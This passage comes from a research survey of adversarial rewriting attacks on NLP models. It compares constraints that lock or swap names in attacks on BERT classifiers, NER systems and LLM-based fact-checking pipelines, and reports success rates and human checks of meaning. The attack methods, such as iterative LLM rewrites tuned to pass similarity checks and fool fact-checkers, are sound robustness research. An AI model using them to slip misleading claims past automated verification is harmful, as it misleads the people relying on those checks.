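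Some samples may not be adversarial. One rewrite turns the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive into a "software maker", and the classifier's answer changes from business to technology, which is reasonable for a text about a software company. The attack's design encourages such shifts. For each label, Xu and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT on texts with all the other labels, so that its suggestions would be more likely to mislead the classifier. When there are only two labels, the version that rewrites negative film reviews has trained only on positive ones. One negative review complained that a film would not convince intelligent viewers, and the rewritten review calls it "this rather intelligent movie".

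Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *R&R*, this time with a human evaluation. They describe no rule about names. The new version scores each rewrite on fluency, similarity and how close it comes to fooling the classifier, and it tends to reject changes that lower the score. Every ten steps, it also undoes changes not needed to fool the classifier. This probably protects many names as a side effect. In their sample about a basketball game, both players and both teams keep their names and roles.

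The attack's success rate against BERT ranged from 10.8% on a set of short questions to 63.4% on film reviews. Two crowd workers judged each sampled rewrite. Their average agreement that the original label still applied, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for news, 0.85 for film reviews and 0.76 for hate speech. Their average ratings for whether the meaning was the same were between 3.48 and 4.12 out of 5, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". They did not judge labels for fake news, the task where a changed name or fact is most likely to matter, because the researchers considered it too hard for them.

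### The same names in different roles

Even a rule that kept every name in the sentence would allow its meaning to change, because the names could switch roles. "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" contain the same words, but the plaintiff and the defendant have changed places. RewritingSampler's similarity score cannot detect the swap either, because a sum of word embeddings ignores word order.

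| Rewrite of "Smith sued Jones" | Names fixed in place | Names present | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith prosecuted Jones | allowed | allowed | no |
| Jones was sued by Smith | forbidden | allowed | yes |
| Jones sued Smith | forbidden | allowed | no |

Requiring names to stay in their original positions prevents a rewrite from swapping them, but it also prevents a harmless change to the passive voice. Both changes are possible if the names can move. Under either rule, the rewrite can still change the verb.

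*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) showed that models of the time often missed differences of this kind, such as that between "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The dataset has 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. People judged which pairs were paraphrases. Models trained on earlier collections scored below 40% accuracy on these pairs. Adding PAWS to their training raised accuracy to 85%, so the weakness came largely from their training data.

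Later work separates roles from word order more carefully. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares a sentence in which a lawyer saves an author with a passive version, which puts the author first but keeps the roles, and with a version in which the author saves the lawyer. *Sentence Smith* (2025) swaps roles by exchanging two nodes in a graph of a sentence's meaning. Exchanging the nodes for a snake and a tiger, for example, changes which animal bites the other. An attack could instead use such a graph to reject any rewrite that gives a name a new role, but it would then depend on the accuracy of the software that builds the graph.

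### Rewriting by large language models

Large language models can fluently rewrite a whole text at once, which leaves no fixed word positions for locking names in place. Researchers instead ask the model to preserve the meaning and check the result afterwards. For instance, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instructs a model to reword each test question five times without changing its meaning, then validates the rewordings and excludes the few bad cases.

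In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate how similar each rewrite is to the original, from 1 to 10. A rewrite must score at least 6 or 7, depending on the model. They have no separate rule for names. The more elaborate of their two attacks fooled GPT-4o in 65.48% of cases on false political statements from the LIAR dataset.

Sultana and colleagues chose a language model for their meaning check because scores based on embeddings can miss opposites, and they also cite evidence that BERT represents names unreliably. But they acknowledge that the check let through rewrites with invented content. In one of their examples, the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the solar company Solyndra was rewritten to say that he "supported" it. Both names keep their roles, but the new claim is weaker and could be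 true even though the original is false. The paper reports no human judgements of how many successful rewrites kept their meaning, so its success rate is best read as an upper limit on the share of rewrites that succeeded and kept their meaning.

*SPARTA* (2025) found similar leniency in a different task, in which a model uses a text description to mark an object in an image. Language models accepted wordy or vague paraphrases, including one that described a sauce without naming it, which could have been oil or dressing. The evaluation therefore uses a text-pattern filter and a similarity threshold as well as a language model's judgment.

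Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, check the central claim separately. Their targets are fact-checking systems that search for evidence and then judge a political statement true or false. One language model rewrites the statement, and another revises the instructions after each failure, with at most ten attempts. Every rewrite must pass four checks:

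- The cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings must be at least 0.61.
- BERTScore, which compares the texts token by token, must be at least 0.77.
- GPT-4o must confirm that the core assertion is unchanged.
- A smaller model must find the text grammatical and readable.

There is no separate rule for names here either. The similarity thresholds might miss a swap of plaintiff and defendant. The check on the core assertion should catch it, but it is unknown how reliably it does so.

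The attack succeeded in 19.95%, 30.35% and 40.34% of cases against three modern systems. It succeeded in 97.02% of cases against an older system that matches keywords, partly because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded in at most 3.90% of cases against the modern systems. These four attacks had to use a substitute model, however, because they need probabilities that the real systems do not provide.

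To set the similarity thresholds, three people compared 200 statements with rewrites. Their agreement on whether the meaning was the same was 0.610 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nobody then checked the rewrites that fooled the systems, which used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" can be true when "the senator took a bribe" is false, so in some of these cases the systems may have correctly judged a weaker claim, although Bethany and colleagues regard the changes as stylistic.

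Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, go furthest in separating the checks. Their aim is to turn existing test cases into harder ones with the same answer. A language model proposes changes to the input over four generations, and the search keeps the versions on which the tested model does worst. Each version must pass three checks:

- Correctness: the input still contains what is needed to derive the expected answer.
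- Realism: the input could plausibly occur in the field it comes from.
- Validity: the test software can still run the case.

For the correctness check, a model first lists the facts in the original input that the expected answer depends on. Another call then checks whether each one appears in the new version. This protects a name only when the answer depends on it. A patient's name must stay if the expected answer uses it, but may change if the answer says only that "the patient" is eligible. The check's instructions also cover roles, stating that a person who was a document's author in the original must not count as preserved if the new version mentions them as a reviewer.

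This is close to what the earlier examples require, since whether a name matters depends on the question. It also allows large additions. In one case, the search added a formal preamble with the names and addresses of the two companies in a confidentiality agreement. The clauses that determined the answer stayed the same, but the average score of the largest model tested fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, with its reasoning mode off, on 200 cases each from collections of financial, medical and legal questions. Accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points on average. The search made just over half of the cases harder, while asking a model for a single harder version, under the same checks, made about 13% of them harder.

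The evidence that the checks work is mixed. The realism check matched the majority human judgment in 85.0% of medical cases but only 51.7% of financial ones. People also reviewed 40 altered cases, half of which the correctness check had rejected. They accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 rejected ones. Either the check was too strict or the reviewers overlooked errors.

To test the check, the researchers labelled another set of financial cases themselves. The check matched their verdict on 18 of the 21 cases where they agreed, and it caught 15 of the 17 they considered incorrect. In one of the two it missed, a shifted time period made the answer wrong. In the other, the numbers were intact but the location no longer matched.

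## The two constraints compared on one task: attacks on named entity recognition

Attacks can use NER software to find names, but they can also target the software itself. The correct output is then a label for each word, such as "place" or "not a name". Replacing "Japan" with "China" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" makes the sentence false, but the correct label for the last word is still "place". Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, use this example to justify attacks that swap names. They also ran attacks that leave the names unchanged, using the same sentences and models, so the two constraints can be compared.

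### How the two attacks work

Dirkson and colleagues attacked BERT models trained on four datasets: news articles (CoNLL-2003), online discussions with unusual names (W-NUT 2017), and two biomedical collections (NCBI disease and BC5CDR) whose entities are diseases and chemicals. They took about 500 test sentences from each dataset and attacked every entity that the model had labelled correctly, one at a time.

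The usual labels mark the first word of an entity with B, any later words with I and all other words with O. In "The Republic of China bought flowers", "Republic" begins a place, and "of" and "China" continue it. An attack succeeds fully when the model mislabels the whole entity. It succeeds partially if, for example, changing "bought" to "purchased" makes the model mark only "China" as a place.

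The context attack is names-fixed. It first ranks the words around the entity much as LLM-Attack does, by how far the correct label's score falls without each one. But it deletes the word instead of hiding it, and its scores are logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. If deleting word w makes the model choose a wrong label Ȳ, the attack adds the rise in that label's score:

I_w = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X_−w)] + [F_Ȳ(X_−w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

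Here X is the sentence, X_−w is the sentence without the word w, and F_Y is the score of the correct label Y. Suppose "China" scores 6 for "place" and 1 for "not a name". Deleting "flowers" lowers the "place" score to 5, so "flowers" has an importance of 1. Deleting "bought" lowers the "place" score from 6 to 2 and raises the "not a name" score from 1 to 3. This changes the label to "not a name", so "bought" has an importance of 4 + 2 = 6. If an entity has several words, the attack adds up w's importance for each of them. It never changes stopwords or other entities.

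The attack then starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 synonyms in the same embeddings that TextFooler uses. Each synonym must be the same part of speech as the original word and have a similarity to it above 0.5, which allows "obtained" for "bought" but not "forfeited". The new sentence must also score at least 0.8 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

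If any remaining synonym makes the model mislabel the whole entity, the attack chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it takes the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most and goes on to the next word. It keeps the original word if no synonym lowers the score. The attack fails if it runs out of words to try.

The entity attack is simpler and changes only names. To replace an entity, it draws 50 random entities of the same type from the dataset, tries each in the sentence, and discards any that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. If several of the remaining candidates fool the model, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. It leaves any other entities in the sentence unchanged.

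### What fooled BERT

The table gives the share of correctly labelled entities that the model mislabelled completely after each attack. BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical text, while SciBERT was trained from scratch with its own scientific vocabulary.

| Dataset and model | Context attack | Entity attack |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, BERT | 36.3% | 97.5% |
| W-NUT 2017, BERT | 42.2% | 89.5% |
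| NCBI disease, BERT | 20.2% | 99.2% |
| NCBI disease, BioBERT | 20.9% | 99.2% |
| NCBI disease, SciBERT | 26.4% | 99.4% |
| BC5CDR, BERT | 38.8% | 99.4% |
| BC5CDR, BioBERT | 37.9% | 99.4% |
| BC5CDR, SciBERT | 45.0% | 99.3% |

The entity attack did far better everywhere, although it tried at most 50 texts per entity, while the context attack could change many words, with up to 50 synonyms for each. The size of the search space therefore does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a synonym has to stay close to the old word, whereas a name only has to be of the same type. In one case, the entity attack replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", the name of a village in Tajikistan.

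Context attacks needed few changes, and on the two general datasets one changed word was enough in over 75% of cases. That word was usually within a word or two of the entity and was often a verb. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", worked well. Distant words mattered mainly in lists, where "seven Italians" helps to identify "six Zaireans".

Dirkson and colleagues also report partial success on another 29.3% to 53.3% of entities, which would bring the total on CoNLL-2003 to 87.3%. That total is doubtful because the model can't partly mislabel a one-word entity. A partial rate of 51.0% on CoNLL-2003 would therefore require over half the entities to be longer than one word, which seems unlikely in news full of countries and surnames. The partial rates may include the full successes.

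Four doctoral students with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of original and altered sentences from 1 to 5.

| Mean grammaticality | Unaltered sentences | Context attack | Entity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, judge 1 | 3.51 | 3.05 | 3.30 |
| News, judge 2 | 4.34 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Biomedical, judge 3 | 4.43 | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| Biomedical, judge 4 | 4.78 | 4.35 | 4.67 |

All four drops in grammar scores after the context attack were statistically significant, but none of the changes after the entity attack were. Swapping one name for another usually keeps a sentence grammatical, whereas the synonym lookup sometimes turned "open" into "openness", or "surfed the Internet" into "paddled the Internet". But the judges agreed only weakly, and judge 3 scored the two attacks almost the same. The judges rated only grammar, so their scores don't show whether the original labels were still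 correct.

### RockNER: one test set for all models

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, altered the test sentences of OntoNotes once and gave the same altered sentences to six NER models.

To replace a name, they looked it up in Wikidata, the structured database connected to Wikipedia, and drew another from the same narrow class. For example, "Beijing" belongs to the class "big city", which also contains "Bari". Narrow classes prevent swaps such as replacing a country with a village. For people, they combined first, middle and last names at random. With the new names, the share of distinct name words that also occur in the training data fell from 68% to 31%.

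To change the context, they hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and had BERT fill the gaps with words it ranked between 100th and 200th, which are meant to fit the sentence but be unexpected. They then chose one of several altered versions that lowered the performance of BLSTM-CRF, the weakest of the six models.

| F1 | Original | Context changed | Names changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
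| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 77.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 83.0 | 56.1 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 85.8 | 59.2 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 86.1 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 |

Changing names again hurt performance much more than changing context, and the two effects roughly add up. BLSTM-CRF lost 44.1 points when only names changed, 7.3 when only context changed, and 52.2 when both changed.

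The two kinds of change also caused errors on mostly different entities. Of the entities a model got wrong after either change, it got only about 4% wrong after both. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, RoBERTa-CRF's miss rates would produce an overlap of about 11%, so the rarity of context errors doesn't fully explain the low figure.

Many of the errors with new names were confusions between related types. The error that increased most was RoBERTa-CRF labelling places such as mountains and lakes as countries, cities or states. Other errors came from long or unusually formed names. For example, when "Danish Realm" replaced "China", the model marked only "Danish" and labelled it a nationality.

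### How much of the gap comes from the designs

Both studies found that changing names is more damaging, but both also made the names harder than an ordinary replacement would be.

Dirkson and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 50 replacement names fools the model, so a success rate near 100% is compatible with a model that labels most new names correctly. If a model mislabeled each name with a probability of 7%, independently of the others, at least one of the 50 would fool it 97% of the time, which is about the success rate on CoNLL-2003. This calculation is a simplification, because errors on real names are not independent and the similarity filter removes some candidates.

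The context attack also benefits from adaptive search. In a separate run on CoNLL-2003, its success rate fell from 37.3% to 9.5% without word ranking. Both rates measure how easily a deliberate search can find an error, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary rewrite would cause one.

RockNER draws only one name for each entity, but from a pool of difficult ones. Lin and colleagues first gave the models each candidate name as a sentence by itself and kept only the names the models got wrong, so part of the fall in F1 comes from this selection. They selected the contexts to target BLSTM-CRF alone, which may be why it lost 9% of its F1 when the context changed, while the other models lost only 5% or 6%.

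The studies also differ in how familiar the replacement names are to the models. Dirkson and colleagues took replacements from the datasets themselves, so many of them appeared in the training data. Even so, the names that fooled the models were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced on every dataset except CoNLL-2003. On CoNLL-2003, one successful change was capitalization, from "New York" to "NEW YORK".

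*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) better isolates the effect of locking names. The paper tests an attack that misspells words, with at most five letter edits, on 256 news sentences. The attack made BERT mislabel at least one name in 78% of the sentences when it could change both names and the words around them, but in only 27% when the names were locked. Allowing 30 edits with the names locked raised the rate only to 30%, so the five-edit limit was not the main obstacle. An attack that replaced whole words succeeded on 44% of the sentences with the names locked. In one example, changing "standings" to "ranking" made BERT miss "Super G", a ski race.

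Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) argue in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that random name swaps can't establish that NER models ignore context, because the name is sometimes the only clue. In "James won the league", nothing else shows whether James is a person or a team, so a model can fail on an unfamiliar name in such a sentence without having overlooked any helpful context.

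They therefore collected 5,275 unaltered Wikipedia sentences in which the context does reveal the type but the name is misleading. One begins "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture". They searched for names that a widely used NER program confidently got wrong but that a simple model got right when given only the surrounding words. People then checked the sentences.

Older models trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 between 28 and 38 on these sentences, and BERT had about 75. All of them scored above 98 on a control set with the same names in their expected roles, such as Obama the president. BERT relies too much on names but uses context in most cases, so Dirkson and colleagues' suggestion that BERT models can't label entities from context alone is too strong.

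Training can somewhat reduce a model's reliance on names. Ghaddar and colleagues gained 13 points by adding noise to the embeddings of names during training, which forces the model to use the other words. Lin and colleagues replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones, but this raised RoBERTa-CRF's F1 on their difficult names only from 63.4 to 66.3.

### When the right label moves

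An attack that keeps names fixed can still change a name's entity type. "Jackson was founded in the 1820s" is about a city, and "Jackson was elected in the 1820s" is about a man. The attack is allowed to make this change because "Jackson" itself stays the same. If the model then changes its answer from place to person, this counts as a successful attack, even though both answers are correct.

Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, call such changes in the correct labels "label shift". A names-fixed attack needs the correct label at each position to stay the same, but that label depends on the whole sentence. Changing one word of a film review rarely alters its verdict, whereas in named entity recognition, changing any word may create a name, remove one or change the type of a neighbouring one.

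A constraint that keeps names fixed would have stopped the swap in their English example, which changed "the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" to "the 2000 soccer Paralympics" although the model was still expected to find a place. In a Chinese example, "world" became "WTO", which created a new name. Keeping existing names fixed doesn't prevent this, but Simoncini and Spanakis' word-level attacks try to prevent it by rejecting any replacement that is itself a name.

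The example of a locked name changing its type comes from *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023). In a sentence that mentions "Wilson" and "rackets", "Wilson" refers to the sports equipment maker. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes "Wilson" refer to a person.

To avoid this, they replaced context words either with synonyms from a dictionary or with words predicted by a language model. They also compared five ways to choose which words to change, including grammatical links to the name and the model's gradients. Changing five words per sentence lowered BERT's F1 by about 10% to 20%. Predicted words lowered F1 much more than synonyms did, but they are also more likely to change the correct label, since a word can fit the sentence and still change who or what Wilson is. Chen and colleagues measured only the fall in F1 and the similarity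 of the sentences, so it is unclear how much of the extra fall comes from real mistakes by the model rather than changed labels. The same doubt applies to RockNER's context changes, which also use predicted words.

Dirkson and colleagues' context attack has the advantage of using synonyms, which are less likely to change the correct labels. Their entity attack may have changed some. For example, one swap they describe as close in meaning turned "Washington administration" into "Clinton administration". If the dataset treats "Washington" there as a place, a model that labels "Clinton" as a person has made no mistake. In about 79% of the entity attack's successes on CoNLL-2003, the model found the name but was scored as giving it the wrong type, and nobody checked how many of those labels were really wrong.

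Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier NER attacks must have succeeded less often than reported, but they don't estimate by how much. Their alternative keeps the original words and inserts the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence, at least two words away from any name. For example, inserting "Fischer" at the start of a sentence made a model miss "Paul Fischer" later on. The attack succeeded on 55% to 73% of English examples.

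They say that the attack avoids label shift perfectly, which seems optimistic. The attack also counts as successful if the label of the inserted word changes once the original name is hidden. But a reader who saw "Fischer" on its own would also be more confident that it named a person if "Paul Fischer" appeared nearby.

### Large language models as NER systems

The more reliable remedy is to have people label the altered sentences afresh. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, did this for about 100 sentences per type of change. They tested BERT and two other small models as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. For each sentence they compared the F1 before and after the change, and averaged the differences without regard to sign:

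U = (100 / N) × Σ |m_i − o_i|

Here o_i and m_i are the scores on the original and the modified sentence. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 both count as 20.

Replacing names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, such as "Anna" with "Dongxin", gave a U between 22.0 and 29.0. This test also replaced some ordinary nouns with local equivalents. Replacing other words with synonyms, idioms, invented words and the like gave a U between 3.9 and 9.4. The large language models were hardly better than BERT on the first test. GPT-5 had the lowest U, 22.0, and BERT had 25.1.

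Names thus mattered more than context here too, but in most cases the unfamiliar names were easier for the models to label, the opposite of what the attacks would suggest. RockNER's names lowered every model's score, but Lin and colleagues had kept only names that the models got wrong, so the drop does not show that unfamiliar names are necessarily hard to label.

Otmakhova and colleagues also found that the reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were less stable on NER than the other large models. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because those two ran at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, while the others did not. The human annotators did not fully agree on the labels either. Their agreement on the sentences with new names was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

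Models that depend so much on names may have memorised which names go with which types. Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing type labels such as "person" and "place" with arbitrary letters before training their eight language models. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and they conclude that the models recognise names rather than recall them. The test doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it changed only the labels. A model that already associates "Albright" with people could quickly learn that such names now get the letter B.

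In their count of errors, missed names made up 45.5% of the errors of a BERT-based system but only 13.7% of those of a Llama model. The Llama model more often gave a name the wrong type (38.2% of its errors) or marked something that isn't a name under the dataset's rules (25.2%). For example, it labelled "Permian" as a place in a report on Permian cash prices, but under those rules, words derived from place names belong in a miscellaneous class.

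Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) chose rare names to mislead models in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, and put them into short texts where either meaning would fit. For example, "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site" could refer to a person, but "Adomite" looks like a mineral. The baseline used the same texts with common first names, so only the name differed.

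| Share of human names recognised | Common names | Ambiguous names | Mineral-like names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| Flair (an older NER model) | 96.5% | 83% | 41% |

Changing only the text around a name also made most models switch their answer for at least 10% of the ambiguous names. Newer generations of models generally recognised more of the names than older ones.

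Pham and colleagues also gave 204 volunteers some ambiguous names that the models often got wrong. The volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of them as human, compared with 97% of common names. A tool that must remove people's names from private documents still fails each time it misses one. But these misses are weaker evidence of poor reading, because the texts were written to fit both interpretations, and someone who has never heard of a family called Adomite has good reason to think of a mineral.

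## Changing only the names: argument classification and the evidence that names matter

A sentence that gives the FBI's count of firearm murders can be an argument for gun control, and it would still be one if the count came from another agency. Mayer, Marro and colleagues (2020) relied on this idea in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Topic-Dependent Argument Classification*, where they tested argument classifiers by changing names. The paper on CGDTest, a later attack, cites their study to justify changing only names.

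An argument classifier takes a topic and a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is an argument about that topic. Mayer and colleagues tested BERT on two collections. UKP has 25,492 sentences on eight topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, each labelled as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. The IBM collection covers 118 topics and has two labels, evidence and no evidence.

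They took replacements from lists of persons, places, organisations and other names in the CoNLL-2003 news articles. For each name in a sentence, they made one altered version by replacing that name with the closest name of the same type, measured by distance between pretrained word embeddings. For example, "FBI" became "U.S. Bureau of Investigation". This produced an average of 3.11 altered versions per sentence in UKP and 10.15 in the IBM collection.

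The table compares name swaps with three of the seven other changes tested. Noun swaps used related or narrower terms, such as "chance" for "opportunity".

| Altered sentences that changed BERT's prediction (%) | UKP, for | UKP, against | UKP, no argument | IBM, evidence | IBM, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced | 7.06 | 7.30 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| Noun replaced | 13.91 | 14.56 | 7.35 | 8.43 | 0.53 |
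| Adjective replaced | 10.90 | 10.02 | 6.70 | 3.79 | 0.03 |
| Punctuation removed | 8.86 | 9.74 | 4.21 | 2.78 | 0.19 |

On UKP arguments, a new name changed the prediction about half as often as a new noun, and less often than removing the punctuation.

These rates are shares of altered sentences, so they cannot be compared with the near-100% rates of Dirkson and colleagues, who counted a success if any of 50 names worked. Mayer and colleagues also count a changed prediction as a success even if the original was wrong, so some of the successes may be corrections.

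They argue that names in the IBM data can be exchanged because exchanging them barely affects the classifier's output. This reasoning is partly circular, because the correct label may depend on a name even when the classifier's output doesn't. For example, "Nobody wants another Chernobyl" is an argument against nuclear energy, but it stops being one if "Chernobyl" is replaced with "Kharkiv", another place in Ukraine.

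### What the readers accepted

Mayer and colleagues also asked 31 people to compare original and altered sentences. Most were fluent, non-native English speakers with a master's degree or doctorate. Each saw 72 pairs and chose one of three answers: the sentences mean the same, they mean different things, or the altered one no longer makes sense.

The paper reports that 71.3% "found the exchange as meaningful" for name swaps, compared with 61.04% for adjectives and 47.47% for nouns, the other types of word replaced. Adding a conjunction such as "furthermore" scored higher, at 93.68%. The 71.3% must be a share of judgements rather than people, because 22 of 31 people would be 71.0% and 23 would be 74.2%.

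It is unclear whether "meaningful" covers only the answer "same meaning" or also sentences that make sense but say something else. The difference matters because replacing Ohio with Iowa gives a sensible sentence about the wrong state. Even under the stricter interpretation, readers rejected almost three in ten swaps, mostly complaining about unfamiliar names, especially acronyms.

The FBI example is also unusually favourable because the new name is close to a longer version of the old one, so the sentence keeps its meaning. Most people and countries have no such near-synonym.

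Nobody relabelled the altered sentences, but there is some indirect evidence that most labels remained correct. When Mayer and colleagues added altered sentences of all eight kinds to the training data, BERT's F1 on UKP rose from 73.70 to 80.22, which would be surprising if many of the labels had become wrong. On topics absent from training, F1 fell slightly, from 60.9 to 59.3. However, name swaps were only a small part of the added data.

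The study thus makes it plausible that replacing a name in a sentence with a similar one usually doesn't change whether the sentence is an argument. It provides much weaker evidence that the meaning stays the same, and no evidence that labels stay the same on other tasks.

### A constraint that accepts only name swaps

A tutorial for TextAttack shows how to write a names-only constraint in a few lines of code. The code compares the old and new texts word by word and accepts the new one only if every changed word was a name and was replaced by another name. It detects names with NLTK, an open-source language library.

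The tutorial's example of a successful attack uses a news item about pension talks at Turner Newall, whose parent company is Federal Mogul. The attack changed "Turner" to "Knapp" and "Mogul" to "Titan", and the classifier's label changed from business to science and technology. A pension dispute is business news whatever the companies are called, so the new label is wrong.

The example also has the fault Wang and colleagues called a named entity split, since "Federal Titan" keeps half of the old name. The constraint doesn't compare entity types either, so it would let a city's name replace a person's. According to the tutorial, the detector often mistakes a headline or the first word of a sentence for a name, probably because of the capital letter.

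### Choosing the worst of 50 names

*What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the premise holds for models on other tasks. They replaced every mention of a name with a random name of the same type, up to 50 times per text, and recorded the best and worst results. They found the names with spaCy and corrected its mistakes by hand, which removes the problem of wrongly marked words.

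The models in the table below were all based on BERT. One predicted whether two sentences are paraphrases, one corrected grammar, and one did coreference resolution (finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing). "Stability" is the share of texts for which no swap changed the prediction.

| Task and type of name | Original score | Random names, average | Worst names | Best names | Stability |
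|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, organisations | 84.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar, persons | 50.9 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Grammar, countries | 47.9 | not reported | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference, persons | 76.5 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.86% |

(The scores are F1, or for grammar a variant that gives more weight to precision.)

The column for random names shows that a random swap hardly changed the average score, because gains on some texts roughly offset losses on others. The large losses appear only when one picks the worst name for each text after seeing the model's answers. The models' predictions clearly depend on names, but the new names were not harder in general.

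The stability figure for coreference looks worse than it is because each prediction covers a whole document with many groups of expressions, and a change to any group in any altered version counts as a change to the prediction. On average, about two groups changed.

Some individual failures are still striking. Replacing "Facebook" with "Microsoft" in both sentences of a pair made the model stop classifying them as paraphrases. In a sentence about countries "in which the economy relies" on tourism, replacing Greece and Bulgaria with Oman and Venezuela led the grammar model to change "relies" to "rely", even though the verb was five words away from the names.

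Balasubramanian and colleagues could not explain the results by a name's frequency in the task's training data or by its number of tokens. In one suggestive case, the grammar model deleted the surname "Injuin", which BERT splits into "In" and "juin", perhaps because it treated "In" as an unnecessary preposition. They also searched for names that would mislead the grammar model in most sentences, but their ten best candidates lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points, and by 0.1 to 0.2 on a different set of texts. A names-only attack therefore has to find new names for each text.

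All these changes count as faults only because the researchers chose the swaps carefully. They changed a name everywhere it occurred and kept the person's gender, since otherwise "he" might no longer refer to the person named. Grammar can also depend on the name. Replacing "Egypt" with "Philippines" in "I live in Egypt" leaves the sentence without a needed "the".

### When the prediction should change

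Changing a name in only one of two sentences can make it a mistake for a model to keep its prediction, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests with duplicate questions. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, studied this for inference, where a model judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis. "Kendall moved to the hallway" implies itself but not "Peyton moved to the hallway", so changing the name in the hypothesis changes the correct label to "neutral", meaning the hypothesis may be true or false.

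BERT, trained on the SNLI collection, classified only 8.37% of the test pairs correctly, even though the test also included pairs of identical sentences. It presumably classified nearly every pair as one where the premise implies the hypothesis. Adding similar pairs to the training data raised its accuracy to 80.55%, so much of the problem came from SNLI lacking such pairs.

Mitra and colleagues trace the mistake in two older models to embeddings. Names such as "John" and "Peter" have very similar embeddings, so the models match them almost as if they were the same word. This is a problem for an attack that swaps each name for its nearest neighbour, because the model may hardly distinguish the new name from the original, and on a task like this one, failing to distinguish them is the mistake. An attack that counted changed predictions as successes would record the model's correct answers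 and miss its wrong ones.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) states that the label stays the same when the premise and hypothesis share a pair of names and each name is replaced with another of the same type. If "Google bought YouTube" implies "Google owns YouTube", then "Shell bought Texaco" implies "Shell owns Texaco", whether or not the purchase took place.

Large language models don't always follow this. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias", a tendency to judge a hypothesis by whether the model has memorized it as true rather than whether the premise implies it. A model with this bias could accept "Google owns YouTube" after any premise but reject the same inference about Shell and Texaco, and this change of answer is an error. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*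 uses the bias by asking about several versions of a premise with different names and combining the answers.

In reading comprehension, the expected answer may be a name. One test in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) used only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly from the original passage, and replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. If the original passage named Paris as the place of a treaty and the new one names Lyon, the right answer is now Lyon. A model that still answers "Paris" is ignoring the passage, so an unchanged answer counts as an error in this test.

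Names are also unsafe to change in translation. *REBEAL* (2026) tests automatic measures of translation quality by corrupting the text, for example by swapping names for others of the same type or reversing a statement's polarity. Its instructions require a different replacement for every occurrence of a name, so a person mentioned twice becomes two people.

| Task | Where the name changes | Correct response |
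|---|---|---|
| Argument classification | in the sentence | usually the same label |
| Paraphrase detection | in both sentences | the same label |
| Inference | in the hypothesis only | "neutral" instead of "implied" |
| Reading comprehension | wherever the answer occurs | the new name |
| Judging a translation | in the translation only | a lower score |

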